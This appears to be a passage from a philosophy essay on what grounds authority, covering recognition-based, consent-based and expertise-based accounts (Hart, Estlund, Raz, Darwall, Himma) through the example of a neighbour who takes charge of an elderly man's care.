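The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought that a norm could get its validity only from another norm, never from a fact about what people do. In his *Pure Theory of Law*, he therefore ended the chain of norms with a "basic norm", which is roughly that people ought to behave as the historically first constitution prescribes. Nobody enacted this norm, but lawyers presuppose it whenever they treat a tax demand as something more than a robber's demand for money. Kelsen thought the presupposition appropriate only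 if people by and large comply with the legal order, but he did not think their compliance was the source of the law's validity. The weakness of this account is that a person can decline to presuppose the basic norm. Kelsen's theory explains what the daughter would be assuming if she took a guardian's orders to be valid, but it gives her no reason to assume it.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that the chain of legal authority ends in a social practice. He thought every legal system has a "rule of recognition" that identifies what counts as law, such as the rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. This rule exists because judges and other officials use it to identify the law and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Hart thought it made no sense to ask whether the rule of recognition was valid. He compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used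 to check other lengths but could not sensibly check against itself.

Hart's account need not be circular, though it too may look that way because the practice that supports the rules is a practice of officials, who seem to need rules to make them officials. A group of people who held no office could start settling disputes by a certain rule, find that others complied, and count as officials only from then on.

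Scott Shapiro's *Legality* (2011) describes the regress as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody can make law without a rule that empowers them, and no such rule can exist unless somebody with power has made it. Shapiro objects that Hart confuses a practice with a rule. Most people put up umbrellas when it rains, but no rule requires them to. He argues instead that laws are plans, or very like them. Nobody needs authority to make a plan, and several people can make one together, as when friends who take turns cooking agree that one of them will choose the menus. He thinks officials share a plan about who is to decide what. Once they have accepted it, they would be irrational to ignore it, and this requirement of consistency allows the system to start without any earlier authority.

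Kelsen offers the least help to someone who thinks that standing is a social fact, since he denied that facts alone could ground any norm. Hart and Shapiro both trace legal authority to what people do, and Shapiro says more about why participants are committed to what they have set up. But that commitment covers only those who share the plan. The daughter has not joined in the officials' planning, so she could ignore their plan without being inconsistent. Shapiro can reply that a law claims authority over her from the legal point of view, and that whether she morally ought to obey is a separate question.

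VanKammen and Rea would say that Hart and Shapiro avoid the circle only by admitting that some authority is not conferred. They ask why, in that case, we shouldn't explain every other social status the same way and do without conferral. This is a good question for anyone who holds that all social statuses are conferred. But someone who thinks only that standing depends on recognition has a fairly simple answer. A practice of deferring to umpires can exist without anyone having conferred it, and the players have a reason to want conferral within it, because they need a quick ruling on each pitch and voting would be impractical.

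### Taking charge when nobody objects

Hart's first officials gain their position by acting as if they already had it. The same thing happens on a smaller scale among friends. In *Presupposition and Propaganda*, Barnes recounts a case from a 2012 chapter by the philosopher Ishani Maitra. Some friends want to go on a hike but make little progress in planning it. Eventually one of them, Andy, takes over and gives each of the others a task. Nobody objects, they all do as he says, and the hike goes ahead. Maitra thinks that Andy had the authority to assign these tasks, although he held no position in the group and had no authority before he spoke. She calls this "licensing".

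That seems to conflict with the modest conclusion we drew from Cudworth, that something must already be true of a speaker before her words can bind. But Andy did not gain authority just by speaking, since he would have had none if his friends had laughed. We need to adjust the conclusion to allow that a speaker may gain standing through the response to her words, though she still cannot give it to herself.

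Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, explains how recognition by hearers might give a speaker authority, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. When someone says "Even George could win", she presupposes that George is not a leading candidate. Unless somebody challenges this, the conversation continues as though everyone had already accepted it, which Lewis called accommodation. Langton thinks that an order similarly presupposes the speaker's authority. On her account, hearers who go along with the order also accommodate the authority, which then allows the order to create a duty. She applies this to Austin's case of a castaway on a desert island who tells another to go and pick up wood. Austin contrasted this castaway with a ship's captain, who "genuinely" has authority. Langton replies that if the second castaway goes along with the order, the first one's authority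 is genuine too, even though he had none when they washed ashore.

Caponetto (2022), in *Accommodated authority*, argues that a speaker can get authority by presupposing it, because whether someone leads an informal group depends partly on whether its members accept her as leader. Having a brother does not depend on acceptance, so I do not acquire one if I mention my brother and you let it pass. In Caponetto's version of Maitra's case, Jenny takes over the planning of a sailing trip and tells Mark to find a boat in Fuerteventura. Her authority is limited to the trip, and any of her friends could have prevented it by telling her that they make decisions democratically. No one can gain a formal office in this way, so Jenny could not become Queen of England by acting like her, even if many people believed she was.

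Sometimes a person gains authority without even claiming it. Caponetto imagines a couple in 1960s New York. Gina, who used to act, asks her husband Pete whether she can go to an audition. He has no moral or legal right to decide this, but she asks and he answers as if he did, so he may now have a say over whether she goes. If this keeps happening, his say may spread to the rest of her life. I suspect the neighbour's best chance of gaining authority is something like this. The daughter, who doesn't want a quarrel, might ring to ask whether Tuesday would be all right, and the neighbour might say she would rather leave it until Sunday.

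### Whether silence confers anything

Maitra developed her account to explain hate speech. In her example, a man on a crowded subway abuses an Arab woman and tells her to go home, and the other passengers look at him but say nothing. Maitra thinks their silence may license him, so that he succeeds in ranking the woman as inferior instead of merely expressing his opinion of her. Langton suggests that this, too, is a kind of accommodation.

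Barnes agrees that authority can rest on acquiescence without explicit agreement, but thinks that philosophers have overemphasized bystanders' silence. The man on the train might lose his authority as soon as he got off, whereas a successful propagandist keeps his for years, even when many people answer back. Barnes's explanation is that the propagandist's audience actively helps him. Cousens (2023), in *Solving the Authority Problem*, offers another alternative to Maitra's account, on which unjust social norms already give privileged speakers their authority, so the passengers would not need to contribute anything.

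Ellefson (2025), in *Authority, accommodation, and illocutionary success*, argues that a speech act can succeed even when it is defective, and that lacking authority may be a defect of this kind. If so, Jenny can really have ordered Mark to find a boat without having had any authority over him, and there is no authority for silence to explain. Philosophers have assumed instead that anyone who succeeds in giving an order must already have had authority or acquired it on the spot.

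It also seems to matter who is silent. The hikers had a say over their own time, so by going along with Andy they could perhaps let him decide how they spent some of it. Whether this amounts to tacit consent is a separate question. The passengers had no say over the woman's status, so it is hard to see what their silence could have given the man, although it may well have made things worse for her. Her own silence is even weaker evidence that she accepted anything, since she may have been afraid to speak.

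Even among friends, silence may confer less authority than Maitra thinks. Suppose Mark hears Jenny's order, says nothing, and never looks for a boat. The others could fairly complain, but perhaps only because he let them count on him, like MacCormick's man with the rope. Jenny's order would explain why they expected him to find the boat rather than buy the guidebook, but it would not follow that he had to do it because she said so. If he had refused straight away, they could have been annoyed, but they could not have said he had let them down.

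### When people recognise an unjust office

The main objection to basing standing on recognition is that people have recognised many offices that nobody should ever have held. Langton makes this point by adapting an argument Searle gave in 1964. Searle began with the fact that Jones had said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", and concluded, in a few steps, that Jones ought to pay. Langton replaces the promise with a master's order to a slave to fetch wood. If each step works for the promise, it seems to work for the order too, and the slave ought to fetch the wood. But surely he has no real obligation to. Langton concludes that such speech acts create "local" duties, relative to a practice, which can bind someone "even though they should not".

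Caponetto similarly allows that the duties created by accommodated authority may not be morally binding. If Pete said no, Gina would have a duty not to go to the audition only in the sense that both of them would treat his answer as settling the matter. Hart, too, knew that recognition could be a very poor guide to what people morally ought to do. He wrote that a society where only the officials accepted the rules would still have law, though the others might be like sheep and end up in the slaughterhouse.

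A conventionalist, who thinks that standing consists only of recognition, can reply that she never meant to explain moral duties. Himma (2024) defends a descriptive theory of this kind in *The Nature of Authority*. He thinks that an order is authoritative only if it is backed by a threat of sanctions and the person who gives it can plausibly claim a right to do so under a system that the subjects accept or acquiesce to. He treats when authority is morally justified as a separate question, and argues that we can't answer it properly until we know what authority is. Ásta likewise says that her theory does not try to justify the features on which people base a status.

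This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to understand courts or schools. But it leaves the slave with no objection to his master except that the practice is bad, and it doesn't settle whether the daughter may visit on Tuesday. VanKammen and Rea consider a version of Ásta's view without any robustly normative authority, and think it would give up too much.

The conventionalist could go further and claim that moral duties are only conventions. She would then have to accept that a slave would do wrong by running away in a society where everyone, including the slaves, recognised the masters' authority. Few people would accept this, and I don't think they should.

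A better reply is that recognition can matter morally without being enough. Suppose several relatives give the visiting nurse different instructions, and the old man gets his tablets twice on Monday and not at all on Tuesday. It would be better if one person decided. If everyone already looks to one of the relatives, the others have a reason to leave the decision to her, even if she is no wiser than they are. In Enoch's terms, their recognition of her triggers a reason they already had to see that the man gets his tablets. Slaves have no comparable reason that a master's position could trigger. But this reply no longer treats standing as purely a social fact, at least where moral duties are concerned. It also needs a principle that determines which recognised positions people have reason to respect, and that principle cannot be true just because people recognise it.

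Suppose that a year later the neighbour has got her way. The chemist hands her the man's tablets, the surgery rings her about his appointments, and his daughter asks her before visiting. She now has the informal position she once only claimed, and the daughter may have a duty not to change his appointments without telling her, since people would otherwise turn up at the wrong time. But the old man never accepted any of this, and he would like to eat at six. It is hard to see how the habits of the chemist and the surgery could have given him a duty to eat at noon.

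## Authority based on the subject's agreement

Suppose the old man had answered the neighbour's announcement with, "Good, I'm sick of deciding what to eat. Put it on the table at noon and I'll come." She would then have had authority over his lunch, which the chemist and the surgery could not give her even by treating her as in charge for a year. The simplest explanation is that the man's lunch was his to decide and he let her decide it. Consent theorists generalise from cases like this one and hold that nobody has authority over another adult unless that adult has agreed to it.

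### Why equals would need to agree

In "Of the Beginning of Political Societies", a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke wrote that people are by nature "all free, equal, and independent", and that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". People can be equal in this sense even if some are stronger or cleverer than others. Locke described their natural condition as one in which "all the power and jurisdiction is reciprocal", so nobody starts out with more authority than anyone else.

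People who are naturally free in this sense can still have many duties. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), explains that consent theorists accepted natural duties, which bind everyone without their consent. The daughter must not rob or injure her father, whether or not she has agreed to this. But consent theorists thought that people acquire a duty to obey a particular person only by giving a clear sign that they accept it.

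The view is most persuasive when we ask what else the neighbour could appeal to. She lives next door, used to be a nurse, and has done the man's shopping for three years. These may be good reasons for him to put her in charge. But if he started with as much say over his lunch as she had over hers, it is hard to see how facts about her could transfer his say to her without his doing anything. His agreement could transfer it, because it was his to give. If he later complained that she had no business telling him when to eat, she could also answer that he had asked her to.

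Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, thinks this argument does not establish its conclusion. If "naturally free" means that nobody has authority over an adult who has not consented, the premise restates the conclusion. If it means that authority always needs some moral justification, consent is only one possible justification. Equality rules out being born someone's master, but not every other way of acquiring authority.

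So consent theorists have to deal with the other proposed sources of authority one by one. Simmons does this for the authority of states in *Political Obligation and Authority*, and one of his arguments also applies to the neighbour. The man may well owe her something for doing his shopping for three years. But people who do us favours are not entitled to decide what we owe them in return, so doing his shopping does not entitle her to demand his obedience.

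### When agreement counts

People often say yes without binding themselves to anything. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons gives five conditions for binding consent. Suppose a man agrees to what a woman at his door asks. For his consent to bind him, he must know the important facts, so it may not count if he wrongly thinks the council sent her. He must intend to consent, not just nod to get her off the doorstep. He must be competent, which he might not be when feverish or drunk. He must consent voluntarily, so she must not have threatened him or taken advantage of his having nobody else. Finally, what he agrees to must be acceptable. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however sincere.

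None of these conditions has a sharp boundary. In an example from Estlund, someone lends out his car without knowing that the borrower will retune the radio. His ignorance of this hardly cancels his consent, but not knowing that the borrower had no driving licence might.

Voluntariness is the hardest condition to state. It cannot require an attractive alternative, because a patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. She can consent voluntarily because she can also refuse, and if she does, the surgeon must not operate, even though she will be worse off. The man may likewise have no other help and still freely accept the neighbour's. But if the neighbour would have taken over whatever he said, he had no real option to refuse, and his agreement shows very little.

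### What agreement hands over

*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes a 1976 definition of consent as giving someone else a special right to do what normally only the consenter is free to do, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. Consent to authority also creates a duty to do as someone says. Neither kind of consent implies the other. A surgeon with permission to operate cannot order the patient to give up smoking, and the man could agree to eat whenever the neighbour tells him to and still not give her a key.

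The father can give others authority only over what is his, which includes his front door but not how his daughter spends her Tuesdays. Simmons points out that one person's consent can bind another only if that other person has authorised it. This is why the founders of a state could not bind their descendants by contract. Likewise, the daughter could not bind her father by telling the neighbour to take charge of him without his authorisation.

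Consent also covers only what was agreed to. Wolff (1970) observes in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* that a patient who puts himself in his doctor's hands does so only in matters of health and does not make the doctor his lawyer. Similarly, if the man agreed to let the neighbour arrange his meals, he cannot complain when she does so, but he can if she starts opening his post.

Whether the man can change his mind depends on what he gave the neighbour. People can withdraw permission to touch them at any moment. Estlund's later *Normative Consent and Authority* discusses someone who withdraws consent to sex purely to frustrate a partner. This may be wrong, but the partner must still stop. A promise is different, because only the person who received it can release the promisor. An agreement to obey could resemble either. If the man merely appointed the neighbour, as he might appoint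 someone to pay his bills, he can dismiss her by saying so. If he promised her six months and she gave up a job because of it, he may owe her notice or money, but it would be strange if he also owed it to her to eat at noon for those six months. A role of care mostly concerns the body and home of the person cared for, where even an unreasonable refusal must usually be respected.

### Consent by silence

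Most people have never explicitly agreed to obey anyone, and certainly not their government. William Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent". The traditional solution is tacit consent, which people give through what they do or don't do.

Tacit consent can be real consent. Andy, who took over planning his friends' hike, might have said, "I'll hand out the jobs unless somebody objects now." If his friends knew their silence would count as a yes and could easily have objected, they would have consented as fully by staying silent as by raising their hands. In the original story he never asked, so we cannot tell whether they consented or just went along with his plan. According to Simmons's encyclopedia entry, silence amounts to consent only in a clear choice situation without coercion.

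Locke thought that living in a country could count as consent to its government. Simmons replies that many people have nowhere else to go, and that nobody can choose to live under no state at all. Hume had compared such residents to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea. The surgeon's patient could prevent the operation by refusing, but a resident who says she does not consent is still taxed like everyone else. Voting does not establish consent either, since people who don't vote are held to the same laws.

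Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more lawyerly reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented. That person can rebut the presumption. This reading ties tacit consent to actual agreement, but it also means that a resident who can show she never agreed is not bound. Tacit consent is still agreement when it meets the usual conditions, but residence very rarely meets them.

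### What someone would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent needs no act. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes what a perfectly rational person would agree to, what a real person could or would have agreed to if pressed, and what a real person would have agreed to if she had been able. Simmons thinks only the last can justify anything as consent, for example when doctors treat someone unconscious after an accident. The other two are ways of saying that an arrangement is good.

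Even the last kind seems to justify much less than actual consent. I would gladly have bought your house last year if I had known it was for sale, but I do not owe you the price. Simmons uses an example like this to reject the idea that people have political obligations because they would have accepted them if asked. This is compatible with his verdict on the unconscious patient, whose wishes are the best guide to what others may do to her when she cannot speak for herself, whereas the house buyer can speak for himself but was never asked. Enoch finds it perplexing, on reflection, that hypothetical consent could make any moral difference.

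So if the neighbour says that any sensible man would have accepted her help, she is claiming that her help is good for this man, not that he agreed to it. That claim may be true, but it would be equally true if he had just told her to go home.

### Joe and the flight attendant

Estlund offers a different kind of hypothetical consent, which he calls normative consent. He starts from an imbalance in consent theory: a person's agreement must meet many conditions before it binds her, but her refusal is always valid, however bad her reasons. A hardliner could explain this by saying that the conditions only ensure that consent expresses what the person really wants. But then a man could make himself a slave as long as he really wanted to. Most consent theorists deny this, so they already accept that an agreement can be void for moral reasons. Estlund asks why a refusal could not be void for moral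 reasons too.

In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse. According to consent theory, he would still escape her authority by refusing, a result Estlund describes as "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund thinks that Joe's refusal is void and leaves him under her authority just as if he had agreed. The same holds if she never asked him, since a refusal would have made no difference.

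Estlund argues that the attendant does more than tell Joe how to carry out his duty to help, because she can bind him even when she is wrong. Suppose she sends him for bandages when he correctly believes that it would be better to secure the fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe ought to fetch the bandages because the attendant is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high.

Estlund also has to explain why other wrongful refusals still count. If a friend has often lent you his car and you selfishly refuse to lend him yours, he still isn't allowed to take it. But if you never let your roommate play the stereo, your refusals eventually stop counting. Estlund admits he has no criterion for telling these cases apart. He suggests that people may have a stronger interest in not being interfered with than in not having duties. In the later paper, he says the question is still unanswered and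 needs more work before anyone should accept the theory.

Suppose the neighbour finds the man on his kitchen floor and tells his daughter to hold his head still and call an ambulance. If Estlund is right, the daughter must do as the neighbour says, whether or not she agrees to. But a role of care also involves entering the man's house and helping him wash, and the neighbour may not do these things if he is competent and refuses, even if his refusal is foolish.

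Under normative consent, Joe is bound because he ought to have agreed, so his actual agreement is not required. Estlund calls the distinctive part of his theory "anti-voluntarist" because it tells us when to disregard what someone wills. He allows that a person's own aims can still play some part. If Jen has said she will help Len clear out the garage one Saturday soon, whether she must agree to take his directions tomorrow may depend on whether she has other plans. But Len would still be relying on her duty to agree.

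Critics have asked why consent is needed, since whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the injured passengers and the attendant's training, might put him under her authority directly. Estlund answers that one thing can explain another even if the first has its own explanation. He adds that it is informative to learn that Joe's refusal fails, because refusals usually succeed. This is a fair reply to the charge that consent plays no role, but the attendant's authority still depends mostly on the fact that there are injured passengers.

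### Philosophical anarchism

Someone who insists on actual consent and accepts none of these substitutes has to conclude that states have authority over very few people. This position is called philosophical anarchism. Farris (2009), in *Authority, Philosophical Anarchism, and Legitimacy*, distinguishes it from the anarchism of people who want to resist existing states. A philosophical anarchist denies only that a state's command creates a duty to obey it. She can still think that murder is wrong, that taxes pay for hospitals, and that she ought to stop at red lights.

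Philosophers reach this position by two different routes. One is Wolff's argument that authority conflicts with autonomy. Someone with authority has a right that others do as he says because he says so. But people who can reason have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which Wolff thinks means making the final decision about what they ought to do. They may take advice, and may even do what someone orders if they judge for themselves that they should.

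If Wolff is right, consent does not solve the problem. He accepts that people can put themselves under another person's command, but says that they then give up their autonomy while remaining responsible for everything they do. The old man's agreement would explain why he comes to lunch when called, but it could not make it right for him to stop deciding for himself. Later in *In Defense of Anarchism*, which includes this chapter, Wolff turns to a direct democracy in which everyone votes on every law and all must agree, so nobody would have to obey a law she had not chosen.

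Simmons thinks that consent could create authority, perhaps in an ideally free and just democracy founded on a real contract, but he objects that existing states have never obtained that consent. He could therefore change his mind if the facts were different, whereas Wolff's conclusion follows from how he understands authority and autonomy.

Wolff's claim is the easier one to resist. Coyne (2021), in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority*, describes the natural reply that other things can outweigh the duty to make up one's own mind. Wolff himself says it can be reasonable to defer to a doctor. Adamo (2023), in *Authority, Delegation, and Plans*, adds that any plan closes off some deliberation, even one a person makes alone. Someone who has decided to visit her father on Tuesday does not reopen the question every hour. Wolff could answer that she is free to revise her own plan but not the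 neighbour's. But she is not free to revise a promise either, and few people think that keeping promises is a failure of autonomy. Coyne, however, doubts that any of the leading liberal theories fully answers Wolff.

Simmons's objection to pluralism is harder to answer. Pluralists combine several justifications, so that consent covers some citizens while gratitude or fairness covers others. Simmons thinks this produces only a list of reasons that sometimes favour obeying the law, which anarchists never denied. Maring (2016), in *What's the Problem with Political Authority?*, points out that people constantly give one another moral reasons by speaking, without anyone's consent. An elderly shopper who asks a stranger to reach a box of cereal gives him a reason to help. This would be a problem for a consent theorist who thought that nobody could affect our reasons without our agreement. But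 the shopper's request depends on her need, and merely ordering the stranger to carry her bags home would not give him a reason to do it.

Wolff describes a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders and everyone is following them. Wolff would obey, because disobedience would cause confusion. But he would do the same if an ordinary passenger had started giving orders and people had begun to follow them, so he does not think he is recognising the captain's authority. Joe's duty to fetch the bandages, the remaining case, could have the same explanation. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, starts from a similar case, in which someone seizes control of a group in a crisis and tells its members to do the right things. He grants that they ought to obey, but argues that no account succeeds in showing that she gains authority without the members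 doing anything.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need a slightly mistaken order that Joe could ignore without disrupting anyone's plans. Suppose he could secure the water first and still bring the bandages before the attendant needed them. Estlund would presumably say that Joe would be wrong to do this, but it seems at least as natural to say that he would be using good judgment. If so, the example perhaps establishes only a duty to cooperate in an emergency.

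People are ordinarily philosophical anarchists about their neighbours, and the view startles them only when someone applies it to governments. They don't think the daughter must either obey the woman next door or work to undermine her. She can keep to noon because it suits her father, ignore the rule about Tuesdays, and judge the next instruction when it comes.

### People who cannot agree

The arguments so far concern adults who can agree or refuse. Estlund sets children aside at the start. Wolff's objection to directing people is weaker for children, because he counts them as not yet fully responsible for what they do, and so they have less autonomy to lose. But infants and people with advanced dementia cannot consent to anything, and someone must still decide what they eat and whether they have an operation.

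Hypothetical consent may be enough for some people. Estlund imagines a saxophonist who cannot be consulted about surgery. Surgeons could remove the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career, or save them and let a disease spread that would leave him unable to sing. Estlund thinks we should ask which option he came closer to choosing, given what he actually cares about, even if the other would be better for him. This arguably respects his will, because it relies on beliefs and desires he actually has.

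It is less clear what to do if the old man develops dementia. He might once have written, or told his daughter, that he would hate to be fussed over, and now be happiest when the neighbour fusses over him. He formed his earlier views when he could still reason about them, but he may no longer hold them, and he can no longer weigh the wishes he has now against anything else. If he agreed years ago to let the neighbour take charge and now shouts at her to get out, we can use the conditions for consent to judge that he was competent then and is not now, but not to decide whether she should leave.

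A newborn has no earlier views to consult. Normative consent cannot help either, since a baby has no duties and so cannot wrongly refuse. We can ask what a rational person would want in her place, but that is only an indirect way of asking what is good for her. Even if we answered perfectly, we would not know who should act on the answer, because the baby has agreed to neither her mother's decisions nor the midwife's.

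## Authority based on better judgement

A midwife usually knows more about newborns than a new mother does, and the baby's lack of agreement makes no difference to her advice. If authority comes from knowing better, it may not need anyone's agreement, and this could hold for adults as well as babies. Raz built his theory of authority, which he called the service conception, on this idea. It treats authority as a service that helps people do what they already have reason to do.

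### How the service conception works

According to Raz's dependence thesis, someone in authority should base her directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people she directs. If the neighbour sets the old man's lunch for noon, she should do so for a reason such as his digestion, not because she wants the afternoon free.

According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that the neighbour has authority over the man is to show that he would probably act better on the reasons he already has by treating her directives as binding than by trying to work out for himself what those reasons required. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, explains that Raz drew on a comparison with advice. A person might take a friend's advice to spare her feelings, but people normally take advice because it is likely to be sound. Raz thought the normal case for accepting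 authority was similar.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of the subject's reasons rather than adding to them. Suppose the neighbour has already weighed the man's digestion against his fondness for a late breakfast. If he then weighs the late breakfast against her decision, he counts it twice. Raz called a reason not to act on certain other reasons "exclusionary". The man may disagree with the neighbour's decision, as long as he acts on it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz compared this to a court's final judgment, after which the parties cannot bring the same dispute again. A directive excludes only reasons within its scope, so the man may still miss his noon lunch in an emergency such as a kitchen fire.

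Placani illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who has no opinion about slides still has reason to observe the ban if the marina runs better with the board in charge. The same reasoning would have supported a rule allowing slides if the board had chosen that instead. Raz called such reasons "content-independent" because they depend on who gave the directive more than on its content.

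In 2006, Raz stressed a further requirement, the independence condition, which limits a person's authority to matters where it is more important for the subject to get the answer right than to decide for himself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, connects this condition to Raz's view that people partly create what is valuable in their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. A matchmaker might find the old man a better companion than he could find on his own, but the old man would have no duty to marry her.

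### Authority that varies from person to person

Because the theory compares a particular authority with a particular subject on a particular matter, a person can have authority over some people but not others, and on some matters but not others. The neighbour is a retired nurse, so she might have authority over how the man dresses an ulcer on his leg. She probably has none over when he eats, since he knows better than she does when he is hungry. If his daughter is also a nurse, the neighbour might have authority over him about the dressing but not over his daughter.

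Raz thought that the authority of governments varied in the same way. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority over the safety of drugs, although other citizens were. But governments claim authority over everyone, on almost everything, and Raz concluded that even reasonably just states claim more than they have. He therefore denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law.

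The theory gives consent only a small role. According to Kirby, Raz thought that agreement could at most justify an authority that would otherwise fall just short of being justified. This is hard to reconcile with the case in which the man says he is sick of deciding what to eat and asks the neighbour to do it. He seems to have put her in charge of lunch even if she is no better at choosing it. Raz could answer that the man has a reason to avoid the bother of deciding, which he follows better by leaving the choice to her. But he would have the same reason to leave it to anyone else who was willing, so this doesn't explain why the authority belongs to the neighbour he asked.

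The normal justification thesis also has a problem with rivals, because it compares the neighbour with the man, not with other people who might direct him. If a second retired nurse lives across the road, he might do better by following either nurse than by relying on himself. Both could then have authority over his leg and give him opposite instructions. Raz could say that the man would do best to follow whichever nurse the surgery already deals with. That seems sensible, but then she ranks ahead of her rival because of her position rather than her better judgement.

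### A hundred decisions

Suppose the man faces 100 yes-or-no decisions about his health over a year, such as whether a new ache needs a doctor. The neighbour would get 90 right and he would get 70 right, so he would do better to follow her than to rely on himself.

He might hope to do better by following her in general but overruling her when he feels sure. Suppose he overrules her in 20 cases where they disagree, and she is right in 16 of them. He turns 16 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones, so his total is 90 − 16 + 4 = 78. This is better than the 70 he would get alone, but 12 fewer than he would get by always following her.

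He was not especially unlucky. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both of them to be right in about 63 cases, only the neighbour in 27, only the man in 7, and neither in 3. They would disagree 34 times, and she would be right in about four out of five of those cases. Overruling her helps only when he is more likely to be right than she is. If his confidence doesn't help him identify those cases, overruling her 20 times will leave him with about 12 fewer correct decisions on average.

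The example supports the pre-emption thesis, because the man does worse by treating the neighbour's view as one consideration among others and sometimes following his own instead. But the example assumes that he cannot tell his 7 good disagreements from his 27 bad ones. If he could, he would score 97. He might know, for instance, that a certain drug makes him ill and that she is unaware of this. He should then overrule her about the drug. Raz can allow for this by saying that she has no authority over that question.

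Himma doubts that people normally need pre-emption. Someone who can benefit from a doctor's knowledge by giving her opinion great weight has no prudential reason to stop acting on his own judgement. Himma points to patients with cancer or AIDS who read the latest research and use it to assess what their doctors recommend. He accepts that deferring completely may be rational for someone who knows that his doctor is competent and that he is not, since he may make a disastrous mistake if he second-guesses her. The man with 70 right answers is in roughly that position. Himma says that how many people are in it is an empirical question.

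This arithmetic doesn't show that the man owes the neighbour anything. Suppose he had, instead of a neighbour, a printed chart with the same 100 answers. He ought to follow the chart just as strictly, and would make the same 12 extra mistakes if he didn't, but nobody owes obedience to a chart. Or suppose the neighbour wrote her opinions in a diary, which he read without her knowledge. He would have just as much reason to follow them, although she hadn't told him to do anything. Raz himself compared following an authority to relying on technical devices, in a passage that Kirby quotes. The comparison explains well why deferring can be rational, but makes it harder to see where a duty to the person giving the orders would come from.

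### Darwall's pension

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall made this into a counterexample, which *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) examines along with Raz's reply. Darwall supposes that he has good reasons to save for his retirement, that he would act on them better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and that he has no sufficient reason not to follow them. Under the normal justification thesis, she then seems to have authority over his savings. But if he spent the money on a boat, he would be foolish, and it would be odd for her to complain that he had disobeyed her.

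The counterexample does not depend on Darwall's own theory of authority, which is based on people's standing to make demands of one another. Raz himself wrote that exercising authority involves invoking a duty to obey. Darwall objects that doing better by following someone does not entail that one has a duty to obey her, or that she has a right to be obeyed.

Raz agreed in a 2010 reply that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but only because she does not satisfy the thesis. Her expertise gives Darwall a reason to believe that if he invests in a pension fund, it should be the one she names. Once he believes this, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do about it. Raz concluded that the thesis is not satisfied when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it reflects an expert's view of what would be good to do even without the instruction. It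 can be satisfied when the instruction itself settles something, such as which side of the road to drive on or where exactly to draw a vague boundary.

This deals with the pension, but by the same reasoning the neighbour loses any authority over the hundred decisions as soon as she tells the man what she thinks. If she says that an ache needs a doctor and he believes her, he knows it too. He has a reason to trust her and needs no duty to obey. Better judgement about questions that already have an answer would then hardly ever give anyone practical authority, although most people would take the service conception to be about such judgement.

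Raz's reply also seems to depend on whether Darwall trusts the expert. Suppose a stubborn client doesn't believe her. She still knows better than he does, and he would still do better if he treated her instructions as binding. It would be strange if his distrust gave her authority over him when she had none over clients who believed her. Raz could say that the stubborn client ought to believe her, and that he would then not need her authority either. That is probably right, but it means he needs to trust her expertise rather than have a duty to obey her.

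Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, but they think neither philosopher has the right conception of authority and propose a third.

### Being right and being in charge

Himma goes further than Darwall by imagining an adviser who cannot be wrong about what morality requires and never tells anyone to do anything else. People ought to do everything she says, but they already had a duty to do it. Himma concludes that her directives add nothing, and that even a perfect record would not give her the authority to create duties.

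He accepts that a traffic rule is different. Once an authority has told everyone to drive on the right, a driver has a new reason to do so. But Himma thinks that someone who then drives on the left does wrong because she endangers the people who keep to the rule, not because she disobeys whoever made it. If so, even the cases Raz retains in his reply to Darwall involve no duty of obedience owed to the authority.

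Himma also asks who may enforce a duty. If someone else's child steals from me, the child has wronged me, but it would normally be up to her parents to punish her. Himma says this is because the child owes her parents a duty to obey them. It would make no difference if I were better at raising children than they are. One can doubt whether people may punish only those who owe them obedience, but the example shows that being right about what a child should do doesn't settle who may make her do it.

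Himma compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia make exactly the laws that right reason requires. They also regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. The officials of Consentia are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them, can remove them and get a proper hearing. The normal justification thesis implies that Coercia is legitimate and leaves open whether Consentia is. Himma takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the thesis, at least as a sufficient condition for legitimacy.

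Raz could reply that he did not present the thesis as always sufficient, and that the independence condition may leave some decisions to the Coercians even if they will make mistakes. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) argues against Himma that the service conception contains substantive limits, although Raz set them out "reluctantly and equivocally". The Coercians may also have no way of knowing that officials who despise them are always right. But if they had examined fifty years of laws and found no mistakes, they would have excellent reasons to comply with the next one, and I still doubt they would owe it to the officials to do so.

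In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. He denies that this settles who should rule, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks doctors are not a counterexample, because their right to treat us comes mainly from our consent.

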